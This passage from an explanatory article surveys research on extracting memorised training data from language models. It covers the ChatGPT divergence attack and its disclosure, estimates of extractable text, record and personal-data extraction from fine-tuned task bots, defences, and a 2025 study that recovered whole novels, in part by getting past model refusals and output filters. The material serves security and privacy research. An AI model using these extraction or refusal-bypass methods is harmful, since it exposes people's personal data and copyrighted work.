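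The rate at which a model leaks training data is a poor guide to how much it has memorised. Pythia 1.4B copied training data at twice the rate of GPT-Neo 6B, and at first it also produced more distinct passages. After tens of billions of tokens, it began to repeat passages, and GPT-Neo 6B overtook it in the number of distinct ones.

### Checking matches against a reference corpus

OpenAI has not released ChatGPT's training data, so the researchers checked its output against the same 9 TB collection of web text they had used for GPT-2. The collection combines four datasets made for training language models: the Pile (400 GB), RefinedWeb (1,080 GB), RedPajama (2,240 GB) and Dolma (5,600 GB). As before, to count as memorised, an output had to share a run of at least 50 tokens with the collection, and the run had to be varied enough to exclude repeated spaces and lists of numbers.

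Any such corpus misses some of the real training data, so the counts are minimums. Nasr and colleagues repeated the count with random samples of their corpus to see how much its size mattered. With a 200 GB sample, they would have found slightly under 20% of the matches. Extrapolating from these results, they estimated that doubling the full corpus would add only about 20% more matches.

That estimate was probably too optimistic, because it assumes any added text would resemble the text already there. The hand search of 494 outputs found more than twice as many matches as the automatic check against the corpus, partly because the hand search accepted near-copies while the automatic check required at least 80% of an output's tokens to be in exact matches. But the four datasets also differ a lot in which matches they contain. RefinedWeb had the fewest matches although it is more than twice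 the size of the Pile, and nearly all of RedPajama's matches were also in the other datasets.

The method works best on text that many sites have copied, because the corpus is more likely to contain it. A passage that ChatGPT learned from a single obscure page could easily be missing from all four datasets, and the researchers would then have counted it as invented.

### What came out of ChatGPT

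Using text-only access, Nasr and colleagues found that certain prompts made ChatGPT stop responding as a chatbot and output training data at about 150 times the usual rate. Roughly 3% of the tokens it then produced were part of sequences copied from its training data, about three times the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct.

The researchers recovered over 10,000 different passages of training data from ChatGPT with $200 of queries. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the later, peer-reviewed version of the paper, reports 27,171 passages for the same amount. Several hundred of the passages were longer than 1,000 characters, and the longest, from a website's terms of service, had over 4,000.

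Much of the extracted text was as unremarkable as GPT-2's had been, including copyright notices, lists of countries and stray JavaScript. ChatGPT also reproduced paragraphs from novels, the whole of Poe's "The Raven", the abstract of a *Nature* paper, and web addresses containing random strings that nobody could guess. One output was an exact bitcoin address. ChatGPT sometimes joined two memorised texts, such as the wording of two software licences.

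The 2023 paper reports that 16.9% of 15,000 outputs contained memorised personal information. The researchers searched for phone numbers, email addresses and postal addresses with fixed patterns, and used a language model to pick out names, birthdays and social media accounts. They then looked up each item in the corpus. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal information, 85.8% included at least some real information. For the 2025 version, they searched only for phone numbers and email addresses, using patterns, and found them in 1,455 of 15,309 outputs (9.5%).

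The data was probably less sensitive than these percentages make it sound. The 16.9% corresponds to about 2,500 outputs, but the researchers report identifying information for dozens of individuals, so the rest presumably includes business contact details and repeats. All of it was already on the web, which is how they confirmed it. Someone who had since taken down an old page showing their phone number would still have reason to object.

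Nasr and colleagues suspect, but did not establish, that ChatGPT memorised so much because OpenAI trained it on the same text many times, which helps a small, fast model perform well. When they tested open models whose developers had varied the number of passes through the data, they could extract a larger share of the training text from models trained with more passes.

### Estimating the total from a sample

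The researchers spent $200 to extract the 10,000 passages. To estimate how much an attacker with a larger budget could extract, they used methods that ecologists use to count animals.

The simplest way to estimate a population's size is mark and recapture. Someone catches and marks $N$ fish, releases them, later catches $K$ fish, and finds that $L$ of these have marks. The estimated population is $NK/L$. This assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch, but some memorised passages are much easier to extract than others.

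The method can badly underestimate the number of memorised passages. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of a model's memorised output comes from 100 common passages and the other half from 10,000 rare ones. Someone collects two batches of 200 memorised outputs. Each batch will contain about 163 different passages, and about 41 will be in both, nearly all of them common. The formula gives about 650 passages, but the true number is 10,100.

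The researchers used a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed, which makes no assumption that all passages are equally likely. In its simplest form, the chance that the next memorised output will be new is

$$P(\text{new})\approx\frac{n_1}{N}$$

where $N$ now stands for the number of memorised outputs so far, counting repeats, and $n_1$ for the number of passages seen exactly once. If most passages have appeared only once, many more must be waiting. Over 93% of the passages from ChatGPT had appeared once, which puts the chance of a new one at roughly 80%. To look further ahead, the researchers simulated the next output using such probabilities, updated the counts and repeated the process millions of times.

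This gave at least 1.5 million different 50-token sequences, a figure that Nasr and colleagues advise against using. The formula predicts the next output well but gives little information about much later ones. In the invented case, it correctly estimates a 68% chance of a new passage after 200 outputs. If there were 100,000 rare passages instead of 10,000, the sample would look almost identical and the estimate would still be 68%.

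The method had also underestimated memorisation in GPT-Neo 6B. From a billion generated tokens, it predicted 3.6 million different memorised sequences, but generating 500 times as much text yielded over 30 million. The prediction became stable only when it was based on about 500 million memorised sequences, and ChatGPT had yielded well under a thousandth of that number.

The researchers' preferred estimate of how much memorised text could be extracted from ChatGPT relies on a comparison with public models. ChatGPT produced new memorised sequences faster than any public model they had tested, with little sign of slowing down. If its rate eventually levelled off the way GPT-Neo 6B's did, the total would be hundreds of millions of 50-token sequences, or about a gigabyte of text. The total is only about a gigabyte because the sequences overlap heavily, so each new one adds about one token of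 text.

The estimate that a gigabyte of training data could be extracted is a guess about a model of unknown size and training, based on the behaviour of one much weaker model. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the blog post that accompanied the paper, puts the amount actually recovered at only several megabytes. Recovering a gigabyte would have cost tens of thousands of dollars even if new passages had kept appearing at the same rate. The experiment does provide good evidence for the weaker claim that spending $200 came nowhere near exhausting the text that could be extracted.

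### Disclosure and OpenAI's response

Milad Nasr noticed the odd behaviour on 11 July 2023, while working on something else. The team understood it only on 31 July, when they found long stretches of the output in the Pile. In early August several other people publicly described the same behaviour, but did not realise from the text alone that it was training data. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users at the time.

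The researchers sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August, waited the 90 days customary in computer security, and published on 28 November. About a week later, Neowin reported that ChatGPT had begun to refuse such requests and warn that they might break its rules, although the published terms did not expressly forbid them. 404 Media also reported that ChatGPT flagged them as violations. Nasr, Rando and colleagues describe that attack as patched. They also noticed that GPT-3.5 stopped after a few tokens when its reply matched an article named in the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI, which suggests that the company had added an output filter for those articles.

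The blog post distinguishes an exploit, which is one way of attacking a system, from the vulnerability that makes the attack possible. Blocking a kind of request stops the exploit but leaves the vulnerability, which is that the model has memorised training data and can be made to output it.

The attack did not carry over well to other models, and it did not work on GPT-4. In 2024 the researchers tried it on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and recovered text from 23 training documents for $113, or about $5 each. They could make all 12 open models they tested abandon the task in the prompt, but almost none of the text that followed was memorised. Nasr and colleagues had found an unusually bad weakness in one product, so the extraction rates it produced should not be read as typical of aligned models.

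### What chat training had hidden

A second test gave the more general result. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest recovered passages, which were known to be in ChatGPT's training data, gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each, and asked it for the rest. This is the ordinary prefix test with very favourable material, since ChatGPT had already produced every passage word for word.

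| Model | Exact suffix | Exact or within about five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 3.5% | About 7.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 75% | 84% |

An auditor who relied on the prefix test would have missed more than nine in ten of the passages that ChatGPT had certainly memorised. The instruct model was tested on passages from ChatGPT, its conversational counterpart. The two models were probably trained differently after pre-training, so the passages they shared must have come from pre-training and survived the later training. That makes sense, since pre-training is usually far longer.

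The experiment can't show how much of the drop comes from the chat template and how much from the training, because ChatGPT had both and the instruct model had neither in the same form. Satvaty and colleagues found that the template alone lowers measured memorisation, which suggests that it accounts for some of the drop.

Llama 2 allows a cleaner comparison, because Meta released the base and chat versions of the same model. Nasr, Rando and colleagues gave both versions of the 70-billion-weight model 1,000 short prompts from Wikipedia. The base model's replies contained a memorised passage 9.64% of the time, while the chat model's never did. Someone who tested only the chat version this way would have found no sign of the text the base version had memorised.

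A low leak rate in ordinary use is weak evidence that a model has memorised little, because chat training can lower the rate even in a model that has memorised a great deal. Barmina and colleagues propose a score that divides the leak rate in ordinary use by the sum of that rate and the rate under attack. A score near zero means that the model can reproduce training text but rarely does so in ordinary use. ChatGPT's rates of 0.02% and 3% would give about 0.007. But Barmina and colleagues use the prefix test as their attack, which is reasonable for the base models they studied. On ChatGPT, that test would also have given a low rate, making the score misleading.

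The obvious remedy is to test the base model as well. The blog post considers the objection that nobody judges a chatbot by whether its base model can write hate speech, because alignment exists to prevent that. The researchers answer that providers should test the base model, the aligned model and the finished service, since each can hide a fault in another. The case for testing the base model is especially strong for memorisation. In 2023 it would have correctly warned OpenAI about ChatGPT, while every standard test of the chat model was falsely reassuring. Outsiders can't run this test on a commercial product whose base model is private.

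Chat training still makes extraction harder. It cut the standard attack's leak rate by a factor of about 40, and the prompts that extracted training data from ChatGPT failed on GPT-4. But nobody can say in advance how much harder it makes extraction, because that depends on whether someone finds the right prompt.

### The 2026 study of 81 books

Later work found similar evidence in newer models. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found that, across 81 copyrighted books, aligned GPT-4o never copied more than 26 consecutive words, while versions they had fine-tuned copied long passages. The fine-tuning data excluded the tested books, so these passages must have come from earlier training. The longest single span from any model in the main experiments exceeded 460 words. They also found that the base version of Llama 3.1 405B copied up to 2,680 words, and that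 instruction tuning reduced copying to near the study's baseline.

The study's best-known claim, that fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, is much less well supported. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this measure counts any match of five or more words, far below the usual minimum of 50 tokens. The researchers also generated about 100 times as much text as each book contains, so short phrases had many chances to match by accident. Cooper, who co-wrote both versions of the ChatGPT study, accepts the long spans as genuine.

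The study's own figures support this criticism. In the tests on authors absent from the fine-tuning data, 76.6% of the words counted as copied were in matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in matches of 50 words or more. Aligned GPT-4o averaged about 7% on the same measure without producing a single match that would meet the 50-token standard. Span lengths are therefore the better evidence, and they differ greatly between the aligned and fine-tuned models. For a few books, the long spans alone covered a substantial share of the text, such as 68.9% of *Coraline* in the output of fine-tuned GPT-4o.

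A customer with fine-tuning access uploads training examples, and the provider adjusts the weights to produce a private version of the model. An attacker with text-only access can't do this. The long passages from fine-tuned GPT-4o show that the original weights held a lot of text from these books, but they don't show whether any prompt could have extracted it from the model that everyone else uses.

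## Customer conversations recovered from task bots

A company that fine-tunes a model on its own records and opens it to the public may expose text that was never on the web. The web searches that confirmed the ChatGPT passages could not confirm a leak of such text. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies task bots, a common kind of fine-tuned model that handles bookings and similar requests. Its best results require token probabilities, so only part of the study applies to a text-only attacker.

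### How a conversation becomes a record

A task bot turns each conversation into a list of fields. If a customer asks for an expensive Chinese restaurant and then says it should be in the north of the city, the bot's language model generates "restaurant: price = expensive, food = Chinese, area = north". Ordinary software uses this list to search a database, and the model then generates an action, such as offering a table, and a reply to the customer.

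The developer trains the model on one example per turn, and the loss adds up its errors on the three things it has to generate:

$$L=-\log p(S\mid H)-\log p(A\mid H,S,D)-\log p(R\mid H,S,D,A)$$

Here $H$ is the conversation so far, $S$ the record, $D$ the database result, $A$ the action and $R$ the reply.

Real customer conversations with task bots are full of personal details because the bots need them to do their job. In a simulated dialogue from *Selective Differential Privacy for Language Modeling* (Shi, Cui and colleagues, 2021), a customer who wants to track a parcel gives a full name and shipping address, and the chat also contains a ten-character tracking number.

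Records are shorter than free text, and a five-field record will often have fewer than the 50 tokens that the ChatGPT study required for a match. Much of a record is also fixed wording, such as "area =", which any bot of this kind would produce. In normal use, the model copies the values from the conversation. An attacker doesn't have the conversation, so the model has to fill in the values from memory or by guessing.

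Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker can extract records but not the customers' own messages, because the loss has no term for $H$. This depends on the training setup, and some developers also train on the user's side of the conversation, as Furukawa and Oprea (2026) did in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*. With text-only access, they recovered near-verbatim copies of about 2% of the questions in the fine-tuning data, and an attacker who had contributed some of that data could recover about three times as many.

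Leaving the input out of the loss may not protect it completely either. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) describes models fine-tuned on German hospital reports in which patients' names appeared only in the input. Fine-tuning made the models noticeably more confident about those names. But when the smallest Llama model was given the 50 tokens before each name, greedy decoding recovered one name both before and after fine-tuning.

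### What the attacker needs

Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who can see the probability of each next token and get a score for any text. The attacker must also be able to start the model where a record begins. A chat window wouldn't normally let a user do that, and a company can show customers only the final reply and keep the record internal. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some services return only text, and describe their own setting as intermediate.

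As in the 2021 attack on GPT-2, the attacker generates many candidates, then ranks them by signs of memorisation. In the untargeted version, the attacker knows nothing about any customer. In the targeted version, they know some fields of a record, such as part of someone's travel plan, and try to extract the rest.

Zhang and colleagues changed both stages to suit records. Plain sampling often produced malformed records, so they restricted the model to field names that the bot really uses, which they found by having ChatGPT pose as a customer and ask questions. They also replaced perplexity as the ranking signal, because it favours values that are common everywhere, such as a restaurant chain. Their score is

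$$\text{score}=\frac{\log \text{PPL}(\text{suffix}\mid\text{prefix})}{\log \text{PPL}(\text{suffix})}$$

where PPL is perplexity, the prefix is what the attacker supplied and the suffix is what the model added. A low score suggests memorisation. Suppose a common value has a perplexity of 1.10 after the prefix and 1.15 alone, while a rarer one has 1.20 and 3.00. Perplexity ranks the common value first. The scores are 0.68 and 0.17, so the new signal ranks the rarer value first, because the prefix made it much more predictable.

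### Fields and records recovered

The target was Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on MultiWOZ, a public collection of conversations about hotels, restaurants, trains and other services. The table shows the share of the attacker's guesses that appeared in the training data. For the untargeted attack, the researchers drew 10,000 samples without restricting the field names.

| Attack | Access needed | Correct records | Correct single values |
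|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, all distinct outputs | Text only | 14.4% | 15.0% |
| Untargeted, top 100 by perplexity | Probabilities | 26.0% | 60.5% |
| Untargeted, top 100 by the new score | Probabilities | 42.0% | 70.3% |
| Targeted, best case, top 100 | Probabilities and part of a true record | Over 70% | 100% |

A text-only attacker could match only the first row, and only if the service lets users start a record and see it. That row has 336 correct records, averaging 1.6 fields each, and the attacker could not tell them from the roughly 2,000 wrong ones.

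The targeted attack recovered thousands of records in total. Greedy decoding did surprisingly well, beating beam search, and it needs only text once the attacker has part of a record. A text-only attacker who already knows part of a booking is therefore much better placed than one who knows nothing.

These percentages favour the attacker in two ways. They measure the share of guesses that were right rather than the share of training data recovered. A guess also counts as a correct record if its fields are part of a longer training record. One reported success was a train booking for two people on a Friday. There are only 56 combinations of a day of the week and a party of up to eight, and the 8,438 training conversations probably cover most of them. The study does not compare these results with guesses from a bot trained on other data, which would show how many matches come from luck.

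The attack also did not recover any real customer's details. Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues (2018) built *MultiWOZ* by paying crowd workers to play tourists and information clerks, following randomly generated tasks. The names and phone numbers in the fields belong to venues. The collection has 4,510 different values, and a restaurant's name can recur in many conversations, whereas a customer's phone number might appear in only one. Customers' numbers would probably be harder to extract than these results suggest.

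The training format also causes repetition. Each turn's record includes everything the customer has said so far, so a price range given in the first of ten turns appears in all ten training examples. This helps explain why, in the targeted attack, the share of correct records unexpectedly fell as the attacker knew more fields, and began to rise again only beyond about six. Long records appear late in conversations and so repeat less often, and the extra context from known fields made up for this only when there was a lot of it.

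#### A test through OpenAI's API

The clearest text-only evidence on business messages comes from an older paper, *Does fine-tuning GPT-3 with the OpenAI API leak personally-identifiable information?* Sun, Zemour and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a GPT-3 model to sort Enron emails into folders, then sent it 1,800 prompts that were either blank or random web text. They removed anything the original model also produced. This left 256 items from the emails, about 4% of those the emails contained, but only one in 40 of the items the model generated was genuine. Of the 256, 51 were people's names, and the rest were mostly organisations, places, dates and sums of money.

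A second model, fine-tuned on 149 emails to write a message from its subject line, revealed more than a quarter of the details in them. Subject lines from other emails worked nearly as well as the real ones. The researchers did not subtract the original model's guesses this time, so the figure includes some details the model could have guessed without seeing the emails. Both tests also counted items one at a time, so a name, a sum and a date from three different emails would count as three successes even though the combination would not accurately describe anyone.

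### Why five fields are much harder than one

Zhang and colleagues measured how often the model's first choice was correct when it had part of a record but no conversation. The name of the next field ranked first in 40% to 70% of cases, depending on how many fields the model had already seen. Its value ranked first in only 20% to 30%. Many customers share the same first few fields, so the correct next value for one is wrong for the others.

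A hypothetical booking has five fields: restaurant, day, time, party size and the customer's phone number. If the model gets each field right independently with probability p, it gets the whole record right with probability p⁵.

| Chance for each field | Average fields right | At least four right | All five right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.25 | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 18.8% | 3.1% |
| 70% | 3.5 | 52.8% | 16.8% |
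| 90% | 4.5 | 91.9% | 59.0% |

If each of the five fields independently has a 25% chance of being right, in line with the measurement above, only one record in 1,024 is completely right. One hard field lowers this rate much more than it lowers the average. If the phone number has a 1% chance and the other four fields stay at 25%, the average field-level rate falls from 25% to about 20%, but the chance of a complete record falls to one in 25,600.

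The table treats the fields in a record as independent, but a model that has memorised a record tends to reproduce its fields together. Suppose the model has memorised 10% of records completely and guesses each field of the others correctly one time in six. The field-level rate is again 25%, but about 10% of records come out complete, a hundred times as many as in the table. A field-level rate therefore can't show how many customers are at risk, so researchers have to count complete records.

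Whole records also matter because harmless fields can become sensitive in combination. A departure time alone reveals little, but a name, a date and a train together show when someone will be away from home. Zhang and colleagues had another language model, DeepSeek R1, grade the recovered records for sensitivity. Fields recovered with their methods were rated less sensitive individually than those recovered with older methods, but they raised the sensitivity of the completed record by about as much or more. The grading rules didn't allow a record's score to fall as it got longer, which makes this result more likely.

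### Guessing a value and checking it

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, measured how much of the apparent leak comes from guessing. They built medical and legal conversations from Reddit questions, added invented personal details, and fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on them. The attacker knows a person's name and gets 50 guesses at each detail. The first two columns give results for a search that needs token probabilities, run on the model before and after fine-tuning on the medical conversations. The last column gives results for repeated top-k sampling, which a text-only attacker could do.

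| Detail | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning, sampling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 11.1% | 15.7% | 8.6% |
| Email address | 7.9% | 15.9% | 4.0% |
| Date of birth | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |

Cities are easy to guess, even though the researchers left out New York and Los Angeles, which the model suggested for nearly everyone. Email addresses often contain the person's name. A name doesn't reveal a birth date, and the 0.2% success rate for birth dates is what 50 blind guesses among the days of the last 70 years would achieve. When the attacker had the full conversation with the personal details removed, the rate rose to 2.6%, which is too high to be luck.

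They also attacked a fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose API returned the 20 most probable tokens. The share of email addresses found rose from 5.5% to 13.2% after fine-tuning. That attack would not work on the newer Gemini models that return no probabilities.

An attacker with 50 candidates gains little without a way to check them. Phone numbers are unusual because other services may reveal whether a number is in use. Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues (2025) looked up more than 100 million numbers an hour and found 3.5 billion accounts among 63 billion plausible mobile numbers, as reported in *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*. WhatsApp has since fixed the weak limit on lookups, but still has to tell users which of their contacts have accounts.

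About one plausible number in 18 was registered. If an attacker had 50 candidates, one of them right, and the wrong ones were registered at that rate, the check would leave about three wrong numbers along with the right one. It would work less well if the wrong candidates were other customers' real numbers. The check also shows only that a number is active, not whose it is, although some accounts have a public profile picture.

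Checking fields separately can remove the compounding. In the 25% example, an attacker who samples complete records needs 1,024 attempts on average to get all five values right. If they could confirm each value before sampling the next, they would need about four attempts per field, or 20 in all. Most fields can't be checked this way because no outside service will confirm details such as the number of guests at a stranger's dinner.

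### Defences

Zhang and colleagues proposed two defences but tested neither. The first is to train on each conversation once, recording only what is new at each turn, so that early fields no longer repeat. The second is to make the bot copy values from the conversation instead of generating them, which would leave the fields blank when there is no conversation. Developers could encourage copying by making the same random changes to values in the training conversations and their records. Copying seems the better fit for a bot whose job is to write down what the customer said.

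Furukawa and Oprea tested a defence on similar data, using a standard tool to replace personal details with placeholders before fine-tuning. The tool missed nearly half of the locations and sometimes mistook medicine doses for dates. The model also learned to write placeholders itself, which would be a serious fault in a booking bot. In medical tasks that required personal details, only 64% of its replies were usable, down from 100%.

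Shi and colleagues applied differential privacy only to sensitive tokens, so that training adds less noise elsewhere. On Wikipedia text, this roughly halved a small model's perplexity compared with ordinary private training. On simulated customer chats, it lowered perplexity only from 11.8 to 10.4, compared with 3.1 without privacy protection.

Szep and colleagues compared defences with a test that needs only text, drawing 32 samples after the true text before each name in the hospital reports. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

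| Model | Names recovered | Distinct names | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 478 | 101 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 226 | 58 | 0.74 |
| Differential privacy | 264 | 79 | 0.72 |
| Unlearning a sample of names | 202 | 82 | 0.64 |
| Preference training | 14 | 7 | 0.70 |

The original model had never seen the private reports, so the 478 names it produced must be guesses or copies from the prompt. Preference training, which rewards text with personal details masked, cut the count far below 478. It probably taught the model to avoid writing names at all, which would suit a hospital summary better than a booking system.

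Stopping training early may be the easiest way to protect a task bot. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to read a job applicant's email, phone number and address from a file and output them as fields, much as a task bot does. They tested for memorisation by removing the file. Memorisation stayed flat until the model reached its best score on unseen files, and rose only with further training. Until then, the model could improve by getting better at reading the files, without storing the answers.

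Early stopping worked less well when a few training examples contained values that the model couldn't read from the file. With 20 such examples in 2,000, the model memorised nearly all of them while its average performance still looked good. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues penalised the model whenever it gave a token a higher probability than a second model trained on the other half of the data did. This brought memorisation of the 20 values close to the level of an untrained model, with almost no loss of accuracy. They measured memorisation from probabilities and did not try to extract the values by sampling, so the result doesn't show how many a text-only attacker would have recovered.

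## Thirteen books and four commercial models in 2025

Testing whether a model has memorised a published novel is easier than testing for a customer's booking, because anyone can buy the book and compare it with the model's output. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, a Stanford team of four, including Cooper, tried to extract thirteen books from four commercial models: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They published the results in January 2026. The team recovered whole novels, whereas the longest passages Nasr and colleagues had recovered from ChatGPT were about 4,000 characters.

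### A short opening and many requests to continue

The team gave each model a short passage from the beginning of a book and asked it to continue. If the reply was close enough to the book's real next passage, they kept asking the model to continue until it refused, it wrote something like "THE END", the service returned an error, or they reached a set number of requests. They then joined the replies and compared the result with the book.

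The opening passage was the only text from the book that the model received, so it had to continue from its own output, including any mistakes. In the prefix tests described earlier, the tester supplies the true text before every suffix, so a mistake in one suffix does not affect the next. The team set the temperature to 0 and did not see token probabilities.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the opening passages as asked, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 at first refused. The team got past those refusals, and past output filters in some later runs, but GPT-4.1 took far more effort than Claude.

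### Why short steps help

Suppose a model gives each of a novel's 100,000 tokens a probability of 0.999. Sampling would produce the whole book without a mistake about once in $3\times10^{43}$ attempts, but it would produce a 200-token stretch correctly 82% of the time. Someone who owned the book and repeated each stretch until it was correct would need about 610 requests on average for all 500 stretches.

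Short steps don't help in this way if nobody checks them, and the Stanford team did not correct the models between requests. The chance of getting all 500 stretches right at the first attempt was therefore the same tiny product as before. Their runs worked because the models could resume copying after a mistake. Each new request included the text produced so far, and a model that has memorised a book well often returns to the original after a mistake, as the models did when MemFree forced them to change a word. If one in every thousand of the model's top-ranked tokens were wrong and the model always recovered, the finished text would contain about 100 wrong tokens and otherwise match the book.

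An exact-match test would score that text as a complete failure, so the researchers needed a measure that tolerates small errors but ignores accidental overlaps.

### Near-verbatim recall

Their measure is near-verbatim recall, or nv-recall, the share of a book that a model reproduces in long, almost exact blocks and in the right order:

$$\text{nv-recall}=\frac{m}{|B|}$$

where $|B|$ is the length of the book in words and $m$ is the number of matched words. The researchers calculated $m$ as follows, after removing differences in capitals and in the style of quotation marks and dashes:

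1. Find the longest run of words that the book and the output share, then repeat the search in the text on either side of it. This gives a list of matching runs in the same order in both texts.
2. Join neighbouring runs that have at most two other words between them, then discard any block shorter than 20 words.
3. Join the remaining blocks that have at most 10 other words between them, then discard any block shorter than 100 words.
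4. Add up the matched words in the blocks that are left. Words in the gaps don't count.

Both joining steps also require the gap to be about the same length in the book and in the output, which prevents the method from joining unrelated passages.

This procedure is strict. Suppose a model copies a 157-word passage in runs of 30, 15, 40, 8 and 50 words, with changes of 1, 6, 4 and 3 words between them. Step 2 joins the first two runs into a block of 45 words and discards the 8-word run. That leaves 15 words between the 40-word and 50-word runs, too many to join. Step 3 joins the 45-word and 40-word blocks into one of 85, then discards it and the 50-word run because both are under 100 words. The passage adds nothing to $m$, although 143 of its 157 words are correct. If the 8-word run had been 20 words long, all the runs would have joined and the passage would have added 155 words.

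A block of 100 words is about 130 to 140 tokens, well over twice the 50 tokens that Nasr and colleagues required. The rule will miss some genuine copying, including passages that come out in the wrong order, but it is very unlikely to count a coincidence. A book with a high nv-recall can be read from start to finish, but Cooper describes a book "covered" by the five-word matches of the 2026 fine-tuning study as a patchwork of fragments, possibly out of order, that only someone with a copy of the book could put back together.

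### *Harry Potter* and the other books

All four models reproduced thousands of words from *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | nv-recall | Matched words | Longest block (words) | Requests to continue | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 76,001 | 6,658 | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 60,974 | 9,070 | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 56,870 | 6,337 | 52 | $8.16 |
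| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 3,182 | 821 | 31 | $1.37 |

Dividing the matched words by the 82,382 words in the researchers' copy gives shares of 92.3%, 74.0%, 69.0% and 3.9%, slightly lower than the headline figures. The difference doesn't affect any conclusion.

Claude's version was close to a clean copy, with only 2,421 words outside the matched blocks. Gemini's had 14,961, about a fifth of its output. Some of those words may be real passages from the book that the method missed or that Gemini repeated, but a reader without the book couldn't tell which parts to trust.

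Claude's run cost far more than the others because the model had to process all the earlier text again at every request, and Anthropic charged for it each time. Claude wrote about 118,000 tokens, but Anthropic charged for 29 million tokens of input, an average of 60,000 per request, and appears to have added a surcharge for long prompts. Google charged for only about 208,000 input tokens in Gemini's run. At the Claude Fable 5.2 prices used earlier, Claude's run would cost about $237 before any discount for repeated input.

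The other books mostly gave much less. The next table shows nv-recall for each of them.

| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* | 97.5% | 9.4% | 14.8% | Not run |
| *1984* | 95.5% | 5.9% | 9.6% | 3.6% |
| *Frankenstein* | 94.3% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| *The Hobbit* | 70.2% | 5.2% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 35.6% | 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
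| *The Hunger Games* | 32.6% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 10.1% | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 5.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| *Beloved* | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0 | 0.1% |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 0.8% | 0 | 0 | Not run |
| *Catch-22* | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0 | Not run |

In 33 of these 41 runs, the team recovered at most 10% of the book. Seven of the eight higher results came from Claude. The three books that Claude reproduced almost completely were *The Great Gatsby*, *Frankenstein* and *1984*. Of these, only *1984* is still under copyright in the United States.

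A small share of a long book can still be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* extracted from Grok is about 3,700 words.

The thirteenth book, Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War*, is missing from the table because no model continued its opening passage correctly. The researchers chose most of the books because an earlier study had found that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, had memorised them heavily. That study, summarised online in *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026), found that memorisation varied enormously among 200 books. Results for famous novels that another model is known to reproduce are therefore a poor guide to results for an ordinary novel.

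As a control, the team tried *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published at the end of July 2025, after all four models' training data ended. None of the models could continue the opening, which is good evidence that they were not simply guessing well. But the team never ran the rest of the procedure, the long series of requests, on a book the models had not seen. The control therefore doesn't show how often nv-recall would count a coincidental match, though with a minimum of 100 words this probably almost never happens.

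Much of the text that the researchers did not count as extraction imitated the books. When GPT-4.1 stopped reproducing *A Game of Thrones*, it went on to write a scene with the same characters and much the same events in different words. The researchers note that copyright law covers more than near-verbatim copying.

### Refusals and filters

GPT-4.1's figure for *Harry Potter* is low partly because the model reproduced text from the first chapter, output a statement that the chapter was over, and then refused to continue. The researchers recovered more text when they reran the procedure from the first sentence of each chapter. Those runs used more of the original book and took more effort, so the two results are not comparable, but they show that a refusal is weak evidence of what the model has memorised.

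The other three models rarely refused once they had started, even after hundreds of requests. The one exception was Grok's run on *1984*, which ended at the 24th request, when Grok offered to continue the story in a way that respected the source.

In early trials on the ChatGPT website, the team recovered the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby*, which they couldn't reliably do through the API. They suggest the API results may understate how much ordinary users could extract.

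Gemini 2.5 Pro had a separate output filter that sometimes returned an empty reply with a notice about reciting copyrighted material. Liu and colleagues, who fine-tuned Gemini to study memorised books, also encountered this filter. They report that Gemini refuses direct requests for long excerpts, whereas the Stanford team found that it would continue an opening passage. These findings are compatible, since a model may refuse one form of a request and accept another.

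Liu and colleagues infer from the filter that Google keeps copies of the books outside the model, according to a passage quoted in London Freelance Branch's *Once more, with feeling*. That doesn't necessarily follow, because although a provider needs the text to build a filter, the Bloom filter described earlier can then recognise a sequence without storing it in readable form.

### What the percentages can't be used for

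The researchers say explicitly that their experiments do not support ranking the models by how much they have memorised, although the tables seem to put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first and GPT-4.1 last. They tuned the settings separately for each model, overcame refusals in two of them, and mostly report the run that recovered the most text for each combination of model and book. A low number may mean that the model had memorised little, or that the researchers used poor settings for it.

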